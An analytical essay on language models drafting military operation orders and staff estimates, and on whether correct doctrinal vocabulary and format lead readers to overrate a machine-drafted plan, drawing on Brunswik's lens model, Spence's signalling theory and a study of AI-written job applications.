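# Military vocabulary and standard order formats as signs of competence in machine-drafted orders and estimates

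## What military orders and staff estimates look like, and how language models came to draft them

A military commander uses an operation order to tell subordinate units what to do, when, where and why. Before the order is written, a section of the headquarters, such as intelligence or logistics, prepares a staff estimate to show the commander how its field affects the mission and the options for carrying it out. Both documents follow set formats and use a set vocabulary, and officers spend years learning to write and read them. Since about 2024, US forces have also had language models, programs that generate text one likely word after another, which can write in the same formats and vocabulary. A model can produce a well-formed order in minutes, but the plan in it may not work, and the officer reading it may not notice.

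### The five-paragraph order

The US services lay out an operation order in five paragraphs. Every Army leader from team leader up briefs orders this way, according to *OPORD*, an undated lesson plan for future commanders of military intelligence companies. The lesson plan justifies the rigid format on the grounds that soldiers hearing an order will probably be tired, hungry and distracted, and will misunderstand any wording that can be misunderstood.

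The U.S. Air Force's *Five-Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* is more useful for the content of each paragraph, because it sets a description of each part beside extracts from a real order. That order governed Multi-National Corps–Iraq, a coalition headquarters, from 20 November 2005. The paragraphs are as follows.

1. Situation covers the area, the enemy and friendly forces, so that every unit starts from the same picture. The enemy section gives both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. For the corps in Iraq the first was more of the same, and the second was that the population would quickly lose faith in the new government.
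2. Mission states the task and its purpose, usually in one sentence.
3. Execution holds the plan itself. It opens with the commander's intent, goes on to the concept of operations (how the force will carry out the mission), and then gives each subordinate unit its tasks. Coordinating instructions, which apply to two or more units, come last.
4. Sustainment, which the lesson plan has under its older name of service support, deals with supply and casualties. Instructors warn students that a plan for evacuating casualties is indispensable and that people often overlook it.
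5. Command and signal gives the locations of command posts, the succession of command and the arrangements for communication.

The mission sentence has a form of its own. Here is an invented one:

> 2nd Battalion seizes the road bridge at Harlow not later than 0600 on 14 May in order to let the brigade cross the river.

The who is 2nd Battalion, the what is "seizes the road bridge", the where is Harlow and the when is 0600 on 14 May. The why is everything after "in order to", and it is useful when things go wrong. A company commander who reaches Harlow and finds the bridge blown still knows that the brigade needs a way across, and can start looking for a ford without waiting for new instructions.

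Real orders are less tidy than the standard format. The corps in Iraq stated its mission as building capable Iraqi security forces and conducting counterinsurgency operations, in order to hand the lead for security to the Iraqis. That sentence has no "when"; the start date is in the situation paragraph. Few readers would take this as a sign that the corps staff was incompetent.

A worse fault appears further down the same extracts, in a task that requires the division in Baghdad to take over certain security duties not later than 8 January 2005, ten months before the order took effect. The year is almost certainly a mistake, made either by the corps staff or by whoever copied the extract, because another deadline for the same division is 5 January 2006. The line is correctly formatted, with a task, a reference to the governing plan and appendix, and a deadline in the standard style, so readers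 will catch the error only if they compare the date with the rest of the order.

An order omits some of what a reader would need to judge the plan. *OPORD* teaches Army students to list assumptions only in an operation plan, the version a staff prepares ahead of a possible contingency. The order is also the last product of a longer planning process. The U.S. Air Force guide opens with a disclaimer that it helps airmen write up the result of planning but does not replace the planning.

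The Army has used the five-paragraph field order since at least 1914, when its Field Service Regulations prescribed numbered paragraphs for information about the enemy and supporting troops, the commander's general plan, the dispositions of the units, instructions for the supply trains, and the place where messages would find the commander. The Staff Officers' Field Manual of 1932 kept the form, and most changes since then have been to the names of the headings. Some web pages credit the format to an officer at Fort Benning, the infantry school in Georgia, in 1957–58, but both manuals are older than that.

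### The staff estimate

In a military headquarters, an estimate is a piece of reasoning rather than a rough figure. The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College's student text *Command and Staff Decision Processes* (1996) uses the joint definition of the commander's estimate as "a logical process of reasoning" that ends in a choice of a course of action, meaning one possible way to accomplish the mission. In the first of four steps, mission analysis, the staff defines the problem, its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a solution. The staff then develops courses of action, analyses and compares them, and finishes with a decision or a recommendation.

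Written estimates usually follow the same path under five headings:

| Heading | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Mission | Fixes what the force has to achieve, so that the rest of the estimate answers the right problem |
| Situation and considerations | Gathers the facts and assumptions in the section's own field, and lists the courses of action under study |
| Analysis | Takes the courses of action one at a time and works out what each would demand or risk |
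| Comparison | Sets them side by side against common criteria |
| Recommendation and conclusions | Tells the commander which course the section can best support, and what problems remain |

Each staff section writes an estimate for its own area. The personnel estimate covers the readiness of the troops, the intelligence estimate covers the enemy and the terrain, and the logistics estimate covers whether supply can support each option. The operations officer combines their findings and recommends a course of action. The commander's own estimate has the same format but ends in a decision, and it also weighs factors that no section can count, such as morale and leadership.

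According to the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, staff officers in 1996 normally prepared notes and presented their estimates aloud. An officer who briefs an estimate in person has to answer questions on the spot, while one who sends a document does not. Sections now also keep a "running estimate", which they update as events change. *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on automating headquarters, treats it as the basic unit of staff work. Staffs produced weak estimates in the correct format before language models existed. The same commentary cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of analysis.

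### Words with fixed meanings

Military doctrine is the official body of principles and methods in military manuals. Its vocabulary, phrasing and tone can be called the doctrinal register. Much of this register is ordinary professional shorthand, but some of its words have fixed definitions that differ from everyday use, and a unit that reads them in the everyday sense may do the wrong thing.

Civilians often misunderstand the term "fix". In Army usage, to fix an enemy force is to prevent it from moving away from a particular place for a particular time. A unit with that task need not destroy anything or take any ground. To "seize" means to take possession of a designated area by overwhelming force, so the battalion at Harlow has not done its job if it only pins down the bridge's defenders.

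The U.S. Air Force guide distinguishes "constraint" from "restraint", which mean nearly the same thing outside the military. A constraint is something the force must do, such as holding a reserve because higher headquarters demands one. A restraint is something it cannot do, such as crossing a certain border.

The same guide defines an "effect" as a physical or behavioural state of a system that results from an action, so someone can check whether it has been achieved. One of the effects the corps in Iraq wanted was assured mobility for coalition forces, which its staff defined as insurgents being unable to stop movement along the supply routes or disrupt supply operations.

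The "commander's intent" is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, the set of conditions that defines success. It often also covers where the commander will accept risk. It should let subordinates act sensibly when the plan no longer fits events. Both the U.S. Air Force guide and the Army lesson plan warn writers against using it to summarise the concept of operations. A reader skimming for the right headings would miss this mistake, because the paragraph would still be titled "Commander's Intent".

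### The tools now in service

The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT, a chatbot for soldiers, in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reported that thousands of people used it every day. Its answers drew on Army material such as internal doctrine and training texts. Users could also upload their own documents for the model to work from, according to Tradewind AI, a site that describes the prototype. The Air Force had a counterpart called NIPRGPT. By January 2026 the Army had moved CamoGPT back to research and development and was offering its personnel a separate workspace with more than 23 commercial models, while the Air Force planned to phase out NIPRGPT.

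GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for a workforce of more than three million, displaced the older tools. It opened with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The department intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy unclassified work, and MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among its uses. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", which includes orders and estimates.

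Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast. The portal had more than 1.7 million individual users by the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published in late September, attributes the figure in its title to a senior defence official. More models are coming, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, which covers the renaming of the Pentagon's AI office in November.

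These figures count people, and they give no idea of how many orders a model has drafted. What is known about the work itself comes in scraps:

- Early users of GenAI.mil praised it for memos, slides and award packages, as BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported, and some service members doubted that it could do much more.
- The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects and circulates experience from the field, suggested using NIPRGPT to analyse and compare proposed courses of action. It also wanted a subject matter expert to review what came back.
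- A Pentagon task force built a tool for spot reports, brief accounts of something just observed, for a group of FBI, Coast Guard and military personnel working on the football World Cup. The head of the task force told an audience in November that it had cut the job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, a claim that MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* passed on.
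- Students at the Army's staff college met during an exercise in November 2025 to check a model's account of how the enemy would react, a scene in Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

Such tools have also produced whole orders. In an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a brigade staff described having a first draft in correct doctrinal format half an hour after talking through its plan. Army researchers have also built COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action.

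The shared portal, GenAI.mil, handles sensitive information only if it is unclassified, and orders for real operations are commonly classified, as the order for Iraq was until 2015. Drafting on the portal is therefore more likely to concern exercises, training and routine administration than combat. CamoGPT was a partial exception, since DefenseScoop described it as cleared for certain classified information.

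### Form as a sign of competence

Suppose the order to seize the bridge at Harlow reaches 2nd Battalion at midnight, and the battalion is seven hours' march away. Every element of the mission sentence still has the correct form, including the verb "seizes" and the purpose after "in order to". But the battalion cannot be there by 0600, so the order is well formed but unsound. A sound plan is one that would work and meets the demands of its situation, however it is written. The reader has to measure the route to find the fault.

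Readers of an order have little time to work through it. Under the Army's one-third, two-thirds rule, which *OPORD* teaches, each headquarters should leave its subordinates at least two-thirds of the remaining time. A battalion that receives an order twelve hours before an attack should issue its own within four. In those four hours it has to understand the brigade's plan, make its own and write it down.

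A reader in that position may fall back on credibility cues, which are visible features of a text or its source from which a reader infers quality without checking the content. Five headings in the right order could serve as a cue, and so could the word "fix" used in its technical sense. Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy the reader judges the source of a message to be. A source can have one quality without the other, since a logistics officer may know exactly how much fuel there is and still have reasons to overstate or understate it.

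Readers can use cues in a text to judge its source. A page of fluent doctrine suggests a trained author, and the reader may then trust the arithmetic because of that training. This inference is weaker for a machine-drafted order, meaning one that a language model wrote wholly or largely, regardless of who later edited or signed it. The officer who signed the order may have contributed nothing to its fluency, and the reader usually cannot tell which sentences that officer thought about.

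Some writers on military headquarters already worry that officers will rely on a model's work because it reads well, even though they had no part in producing it and would struggle to verify it. An article in War on the Rocks lists this first among the risks of a smaller, machine-assisted staff. It argues that the problem will get harder as models improve, because coherent prose can hide a weak assumption. This is an argument about how officers would behave, and the article does not report a test in which officers read orders that differed only in their language.

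The question is whether correct doctrinal vocabulary and format lead officers to rate a machine-drafted order or estimate as more competent than its plan deserves. High ratings alone would not show this, because a staff that uses the correct vocabulary and format may well have produced a good plan too.

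## How a language model produces a correctly formed order

A language model writes an order the way it writes any other text, one likely word after another. Its developers trained it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, and this training determines which words it treats as likely. Headings are about the easiest part of an order to predict. "Mission" always follows "Situation", and the words "in order to" nearly always introduce a purpose, so a model that can write coherent English can easily reproduce the layout of an order.

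A model can get the examples from its training data, the user's prompt, a search of stored documents, or extra training on military text. One system may use several of these sources.

### Manuals and templates on the open web

The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced new editions of the doctrine manuals on planning and staff organisation, which anyone can download free. NATO's *Formats for Orders and Designation of Timings, Locations and Boundaries* sets out separate formats for a warning order, an operation order and a fragmentary order (a short change to an order already in force), and for annexes on subjects such as engineers and fire support.

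Teaching material is simpler still. Wheaton College's *PSTX Template* provides the mission sentence as a series of blanks with the connecting words already filled in. One of its coordinating instructions is already written in full, and gives patrol leaders ten minutes after hearing the order to brief their mission and concept back to the commander. This instruction is sensible and in the correct style, even though it was written without a particular mission in mind.

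Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders usually cannot confirm that a particular model was trained on a particular manual. They can be fairly sure that the web holds old editions alongside new ones. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) replaced six chapters and four appendices of a 2014 manual, and the staff college's 1996 student text is still online. A model trained on all of these could take its headings from one decade and its terms from another. An officer who knew the current manual would notice the mixture, but it would look perfectly military to most other people.

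### Doctrine in the prompt

A user can also supply the form in the prompt, with no further training. COA-GPT, the Army's experimental generator of courses of action, works this way. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and put standing instructions before each request. The commander's side then supplied the objective, the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions.

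Those instructions contain five sentences of doctrine. They list six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, then four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. They do not explain when a commander should prefer an envelopment to a frontal attack, so the system can draw only on the model's original training for that choice.

Most of the remaining instructions specify the answer's format. Each course of action needs a name, an overview and a command for every friendly unit. The model has to explain in the overview why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the alternatives. These are the Army's tests, and "feasible" means that the force can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has. A human staff can reject a plan that fails these tests, but the template has no place to report a failure, so the model has to argue in the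 correct terms that its plan is feasible, whether or not it is.

The template itself contains a small mistake of this kind, though people who know the subject wrote it. In the version Goecks and Waytowich print, the sample entry for an aviation unit is correctly laid out, but its command is addressed to the identification number of the mechanised infantry unit on the line above. The values are only there to show the model the layout, and the mistake may have done no harm.

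COA-GPT produced plans that worked in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In the test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, a task force has to cross a river and seize an objective on the far side. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

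Using text input alone and no human help, COA-GPT produced plans that scored higher on average than those of earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. After two rounds of human feedback, its best version came within 3.4% of the average score of a human expert, who controlled the units by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gave each unit a single command at the start and could not adjust afterwards.

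These results are better evidence of soundness than good formatting would be, because the units had to carry out the plans. But the enemy mostly stayed in fixed defensive positions, and some of the tactical thinking came from human feedback, which consisted of the same two comments for every plan. One told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, and the other sent most of the remaining force against the enemy's artillery. The score was also based only on the unit commands, so it did not measure the quality of the overview, and no officers rated the text.

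The system is still experimental. In July 2026, the Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map as well as by typing. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds and plans to study how such tools change a planning staff's work.

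### Retrieval, and a pipeline for training orders

Five sentences of doctrine fit easily into a prompt, but a library of manuals and scenario files may not. Retrieval software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval also reduces the problem of outdated editions if somebody keeps the store current.

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system built around retrieval, developed by a team from the University of Southern California and Army University. Army University's scenario writers create fictional wars for officers to use in planning exercises. In one family of exercises, students act as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and receive an order from the corps above them. Writing that order by hand is slow because the scenario writers first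 have to decide on the forces, the terrain and the events that led to the war.

Hans and colleagues divided the work into blocks of information, such as the purpose of each unit or its position over time, and mapped which blocks depend on which. They then sorted the blocks into three classes by how much a person has to do:

- Green blocks need no human involvement, provided that the blocks feeding them are accurate. The work is mostly reformatting, or producing standard language.
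- For orange blocks the model produces a draft and an expert verifies it, because the reasoning is more complex.
- Purple blocks call for subjective or creative judgement. A person makes the decisions, and the model suggests options.

The scheme of manoeuvre is the part of the order that describes how the units will move in relation to one another. Although it is central to the plan, Hans and colleagues class it as green, meaning suitable for full automation, because other blocks have already fixed what each unit is for, where it will be on each day, and which events would change its task. The system then only has to turn these facts into doctrinal prose. The team chose it as one of the hardest green blocks, since models have had trouble describing movement on a map in that kind of language.

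The positions themselves are an orange block. To estimate where a unit will be on the third day of a five-day move, a coordinating model queries helper models for the unit's tasks and last known location. Each helper draws its answer from its own documents. The coordinating model then infers the unit's destination, chooses a route from a simplified map, and estimates how far along it the unit will be by then. A second round of queries gathers the material for the written paragraph.

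This division of labour is sensible, and it puts the human check on the positions, where a plan is most likely to go wrong. It also depends heavily on that check. If the expert misses an impossible position, the green step will turn it into good doctrinal English, and the design assigns nobody to check the result.

The team's difficulties with maps support this. The model could evidently use the language of movement fluently without understanding where things were. When the team described the terrain in words alone, the model often misread the layout or confused directions, so they had to add software that drew simplified maps and broke routes into waypoints. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

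As a proof of concept, Hans and colleagues compared one generated scheme of manoeuvre with an expert's version. They describe the system's performance on this task as particularly strong, but they report no scores and no independent judges. The comparison therefore shows that the system can produce a passage of the right kind, but not how often its passages would be right.

### Extra training on Army text

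Unlike prompts and retrieval, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train it further on a smaller, specialised body of text so that it writes in the desired style without style instructions in every prompt. In 2024, the Army's Research and Analysis Center fine-tuned openly available models on Army text and called the results TRACLM.

TRACLM is now mainly of historical interest. The Army's workspace and the Pentagon's portal both offer commercial models, which users can guide with a template or an uploaded manual. In 2026, an officer does not need a specially trained model to produce the five correct headings, though fine-tuning can still help with unusual vocabulary.

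### What the form fixes and what it leaves open

All of these routes teach a model what an order looks like. The format constrains the content somewhat, since a blank for "when" has to contain a time, but it does not make the entries agree with one another or with the ground.

| Part of the order | What the form fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | One sentence with a task and a purpose | Whether the unit can do the task in time |
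| Tasks to units | A verb with a defined meaning for each unit | Whether the unit is strong enough to do what the verb demands |
| Timings and locations | How to write them | Whether anyone can get from one to the next |
| Sustainment | Entries for supply and casualties | Whether there is enough fuel, and a usable road for the ambulances |

Here are two versions of an invented execution paragraph for the attack on the bridge at Harlow:

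> Version A: B Company leaves Assembly Area Oak at 0200, moves on foot along Route Green and occupies Attack Position Elm not later than 0530. At 0600 B Company fixes the enemy platoon at the mill in order to let A Company seize the bridge.
>
> Version B: B Company leaves Assembly Area Oak at 0400, moves on foot along Route Green and occupies Attack Position Elm not later than 0530. At 0600 B Company fixes the enemy platoon at the mill in order to let A Company seize the bridge.

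The versions differ by one digit. Suppose Route Green is 12 km long and soldiers carrying their equipment walk at 4 km an hour. The march takes 12 ÷ 4 = 3 hours. In version A the company has three and a half hours, so it arrives at 0500, half an hour early.

In version B, B Company has 90 minutes to reach the attack position. At 0530 it is still 6 km short, and it arrives at 0700, an hour after the attack has begun. To arrive on time, it would have to run at 8 km an hour in the dark with weapons and ammunition. Because B Company is late, nobody is fixing the enemy platoon at the mill at 0600, so the platoon can move against A Company at the bridge.

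Judged on form alone, the two versions must get the same mark. Both use "fix" and "seize" correctly, name the route and the positions, and give a purpose. The order gives the two times, but to tell the versions apart a reader also needs the length of Route Green, which is on the map, and a marching speed, which is in a reference book. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a guide for staff officers, puts its planning factors for movement in a separate appendix.

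A model could quite easily produce version B. Orders often give departure times in the small hours, so 0400 is likely to follow "leaves Assembly Area Oak at". A good model will also have learned some of the relations between entries, and will seldom have a company arrive before it leaves. A current model would get this sum right if asked, and one that works through a problem before answering might do it unasked, but no line in the format requires it.

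This fault is also among the easier ones to catch. The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College counted movement rates and fuel consumption as part of the "science" of war because staffs can put numbers on them. Software can check those numbers, so a headquarters that drafts orders with a model could have a separate program test every march in the order. Writing a program to judge whether one company is enough to fix that platoon would be much harder, because the answer depends on how the enemy commander behaves. Researchers have begun to measure how models handle planning more broadly, using benchmarks such as MA-Bench.

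### Firm wording and hidden doubt

Army guidance covers the tone of an order as well as its layout. The staff college's 1996 text lists "authoritative expression" as a characteristic of a good order, and an order must leave no doubt about what the commander wants. Writers should state instructions affirmatively, saying that supply vehicles "will remain in the assembly area" rather than that they will not accompany the unit. They should also avoid qualifying their directives, and the college dismisses "as soon as possible" as meaningless.

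The 1996 text was an interim teaching guide based partly on draft manuals. The U.S. Army has since made FM 5-0 its manual for planning and orders, so the older wording is evidence of how officers learned to write rather than of the current rules. But many of the orders and manuals available to train a model date from before 2022, and a model can learn the older habit from them.

The firm style of an order may make a weak draft harder to spot. In ordinary prose, a writer who is unsure tends to show it with "probably" or "if the road is open", which helps a reader decide what to check. The tasks in an order are supposed to contain no such words. A model that writes in this style will state "not later than 0530" just as firmly whether it calculated the time or only filled one in because orders usually have a time there.

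Vague wording would not have helped the reader of version B, though. If the order had told B Company to arrive as soon as possible, nobody could have shown that it was wrong, whereas a reader can check a fixed time. The rule against vagueness therefore removes one warning sign but gives the reader something definite to test, which is worthwhile if the reader has time to do the calculation.

Orders written by officers are just as firm. A commander may argue half the night over whether B Company can reach Elm by 0530, then sign an order that shows no doubt about it. But the doubt remains in the staff's notes and in the memory of the people who were in the room, and a worried company commander can call and ask. A machine-drafted order may have no such discussion behind it, depending on how the staff used the model. If officers had already talked the plan through and used the model only to write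 it up as an order, they would know the plan's weak points.

It is also unclear how much useful information a ban on hedging removes from a model's draft. The argument assumes that, without the ban, the model would have hedged about the march and not about something harmless. If it would have hedged about the wrong things, the reader loses little. To test this, researchers could have a model write the same flawed plans in plain prose and as orders, then check whether the doubts in the prose were about the flaws.

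Military formats include places to state uncertainty, mostly in the documents that come before the order. The staff college's format for a mission analysis briefing separates facts from assumptions. The logistics officer's part covers assumptions about resupply rates and help from the host nation, as well as "shortfalls and war stoppers", the shortages that could halt the operation. The briefing on a course of action has to state any significant risk the plan accepts. A staff that follows these formats honestly will write down many of its doubts.

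Fewer of those doubts reach the people who carry out the order. The order leaves out the assumptions that an operation plan would list, and risk appears in the U.S. Air Force guide only as one of the optional items in the situation paragraph. The concern about firm wording is therefore strongest for the order and weaker for a staff estimate, where a missing list of assumptions would be noticeable.

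A model can write "host nation support will be available" under "Assumptions" because staffs usually list that kind of assumption, yet omit one that the plan depends on. Version B assumes that B Company can march at 8 km an hour, which any infantry officer would question if it were written out. A model that chose 0400 because it looked like a departure time has not worked out that speed, so it has no basis for listing it, and the "Assumptions" paragraph would look complete without it.

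### The people who write the manuals

The Army's doctrine writers now use models too. DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) reports that the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, gives every member basic training in approved tools and plans to have one specialist in each division to help the others. The writers use one tool to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, which could take days by hand. Leaders are also working with industry on software designed for doctrine writing.

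So far the models have contributed little of the text. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, recalled giving a tool some early thoughts and getting three paragraphs back. The writers kept one sentence, which he called powerful and useful. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, requires people to review every line a model produces.

A model based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, and the user caught the error only because he or she was an expert on the topic. This is a single case, and the expert was checking a test question, not reading an order under time pressure. But the expert could check the question against the current manual from memory, while the company commander who receives version B would need to have the map out to check the order.

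If more machine-written sentences pass review, some will be published in manuals, and later models will learn the style of doctrine partly from text written by earlier models. The effect is negligible at one sentence in three paragraphs, but it could grow at the specialist schools that also write doctrine, where staff and time are often short and the directorate expects its new software to be most useful.

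## When good form is evidence of good staff work

An officer who trusts an order more because it is properly laid out may be acting reasonably. Until a few years ago, whoever wrote such an order had to learn how, usually on a course that also taught planning. The staff college's 1996 text covers both the layout of an estimate and the reasoning that should go into it, and the Army lesson plan on the five-paragraph order also covers how to divide up the time before an attack. A staff that got the form right had therefore probably had some training in the substance too, and a reader with four hours to turn the brigade's order into a battalion order was right to count good form in its favour.

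How much it should count depends on how closely form and soundness went together in the past, and on whether they still do.

### How good a cue is

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, set out in 1952, describes how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Someone predicting tomorrow's weather, for example, has only cues such as today's temperature and rainfall. The Brunswik Society (2025) compares these cues to a lens through which the person views the weather, and each of them can mislead. Someone who receives an order also cannot directly observe whether it is sound, but can see its headings, verbs, times and signature.

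Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually associated with the quality a reader infers from it. Brunswik called it ecological validity, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a relation, such as a correlation, between what reaches the senses and the object itself. The correlation would be 0 for a useless cue and 1 for a perfect one.

Experts can judge well when they have good cues. In an experiment described in Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed*, 21 highway engineers watched videotapes filmed from a car on 40 highways and judged how safe each road was. Their judgments were generally accurate when compared with accident statistics. The engineers had only the roads' visible features to go on, but those features were associated with accidents, and nobody had built the roads to look safe on tape.

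Later researchers turned the lens model into an equation. They fit one statistical model that predicts the true state of affairs from the cues, and another that predicts the person's judgment from the same cues. The person's accuracy is then

> rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here rₐ is the correlation between judgment and truth. G is how well the person's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts the truth, Rₑ is how predictable the truth is from the cues, and Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own rule. The last term covers anything the two simple models miss and is usually small.

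Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers in which people made almost 320,000 judgments across 259 task settings (249 in the 2008 journal version). Mean accuracy was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79 and consistency at 0.80.

Because the first three terms are multiplied together, a reader's accuracy can fall even if the reader does nothing differently. With average values for those terms and the last term ignored, accuracy is 0.51. If one of the main cues loses its value and predictability falls from 0.79 to 0.40, accuracy drops to 0.26 for a reader who weighs the same cues just as consistently. The real drop could be larger, because the old weights would no longer be right and matching would fall too.

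The reader might not notice when a familiar cue becomes unreliable, either. Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between how predictable a setting was and how consistently people judged in it, so people facing poor cues were about as consistent as people facing good ones. But that result compares different people in different settings, so it does not show how one person responds when a cue becomes less reliable.

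### Why the cost of a signal matters

Economists have studied why a cue would be valid. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are and has to judge them by things they can change about themselves, such as education. Spence calls these signals.

His example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group is worth 1 to the employer, and each in the second is worth 2. Education doesn't change what they are worth, but each unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group only 0.5, because the second group finds it easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Workers in the first group don't get the education, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. Workers in the second group do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer then finds that every educated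 worker is worth 2, and so continues to treat education as a sign of a worker's value.

If a machine gave anybody 1.5 units for 0.1, both groups would buy, and the employer would pay 2 to workers who may be worth 1. Spence's general condition is that a signal can separate applicants only if it costs the more capable ones less. He counts time as a cost, and a language model mostly saves time.

Orders do not fit Spence's model exactly, mainly because staff training teaches people to plan. Correct form could therefore have been a valid cue even if every officer found it equally hard to learn, because officers learned form and planning in the same course. Officers also do not write in five paragraphs to advertise themselves, but Spence allows for that, since his workers need not think of their education as signalling.

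A language model breaks the connection between good form and good staff work in two ways. It can supply the form to someone without staff training, but in an army the more likely user is a trained officer who is short of time and lets the model fill in a plan that nobody has worked through. A reader can correctly infer from the page that the officer was trained, but not that the officer used that training on the order.

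Spence also notes that a characteristic may be a signal for some kinds of work but not others. Tidy orders may be good evidence that a staff is diligent, but much weaker evidence of its tactical judgment.

### The inference with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of plans are sound, whoever drafts the order. Human staffs produce a well-formed order for 90% of their sound plans and 30% of their unsound ones, because a staff that plans badly often writes badly too. A language model produces a well-formed order for 99% of sound plans and 97% of unsound ones.

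| Orders | Well formed and sound | Well formed but unsound | Share of well-formed orders that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafted by staffs | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 1,000 drafted by a model | 594 | 388 | 60% |
| All 2,000 mixed together | 1,134 | 508 | 69% |

With human orders, good form is three times as common among sound plans as among unsound ones (90 ÷ 30). The odds that a plan is sound start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and good form multiplies them by three to give 4.5, a probability of 82%. With machine-drafted orders the multiplier is only 99 ÷ 97, or about 1.02, so the probability stays close to 60%. In Brunswik's terms, the validity of form as a cue is 0.62 for the human orders, 0.07 for the machine-drafted ones and 0.40 for the mixture.

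A reader who does not know that models wrote half the orders will keep assuming that 82% of well-formed orders contain sound plans. That reader will expect about 300 unsound plans among the 1,642 well-formed orders in the mixture, but there are 508.

The change can also be too gradual to notice. If a model drafts one order in ten, the share of well-formed orders that are sound falls from 82% to 79%, a difference few readers could detect from experience. If it drafts nine in ten, the share is 62%. Labeling machine-drafted orders would help, because readers could still treat good form as evidence of good staff work in the others.

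An officer who sends back a badly formed order is still acting on good evidence. Of the 358 badly formed orders in the mixture, 82% are unsound, the same share as when humans wrote every order. Badly formed orders are much rarer in the mixture, however, because the model produces only 18 per thousand, compared with 340 per thousand from the staffs.

The example also assumes that models and staffs plan equally well. If 82% of the machine-drafted plans were sound, the old habit would give the right answer by luck. If fewer than 60% were sound, the reader's error would be larger than the table shows.

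### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of a written signal losing its value come from people hiring programmers, not from officers reading orders. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there have good reason to use cues. They get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

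The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the site also added a button that wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile, and employers could not see who had used it.

The researchers had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood its goal. The other four were generic, such as clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one scored zero for tailoring. The maximum total score was 18.

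Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In the later period, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of $14.85. Proposals written with the button averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals in the earlier period.

The employers were right to lose interest in the score. In the earlier period, hired workers were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each extra point their proposals scored. In the later period, Galdin and Silbert found no relation. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers cannot see how long an applicant spent, and they could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer tended to score lower. The later job-completion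 figures cover 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 before, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Unlike the machine-drafted orders in the invented example, nearly all of which look equally good, the proposals on Freelancer.com varied more in the later period than in the earlier one. Employers could still tell a well-tailored proposal from a poor one, but the difference no longer helped them choose. If orders followed the same pattern, some would still look better than others, and a reader might reasonably take that as evidence of better staff work.

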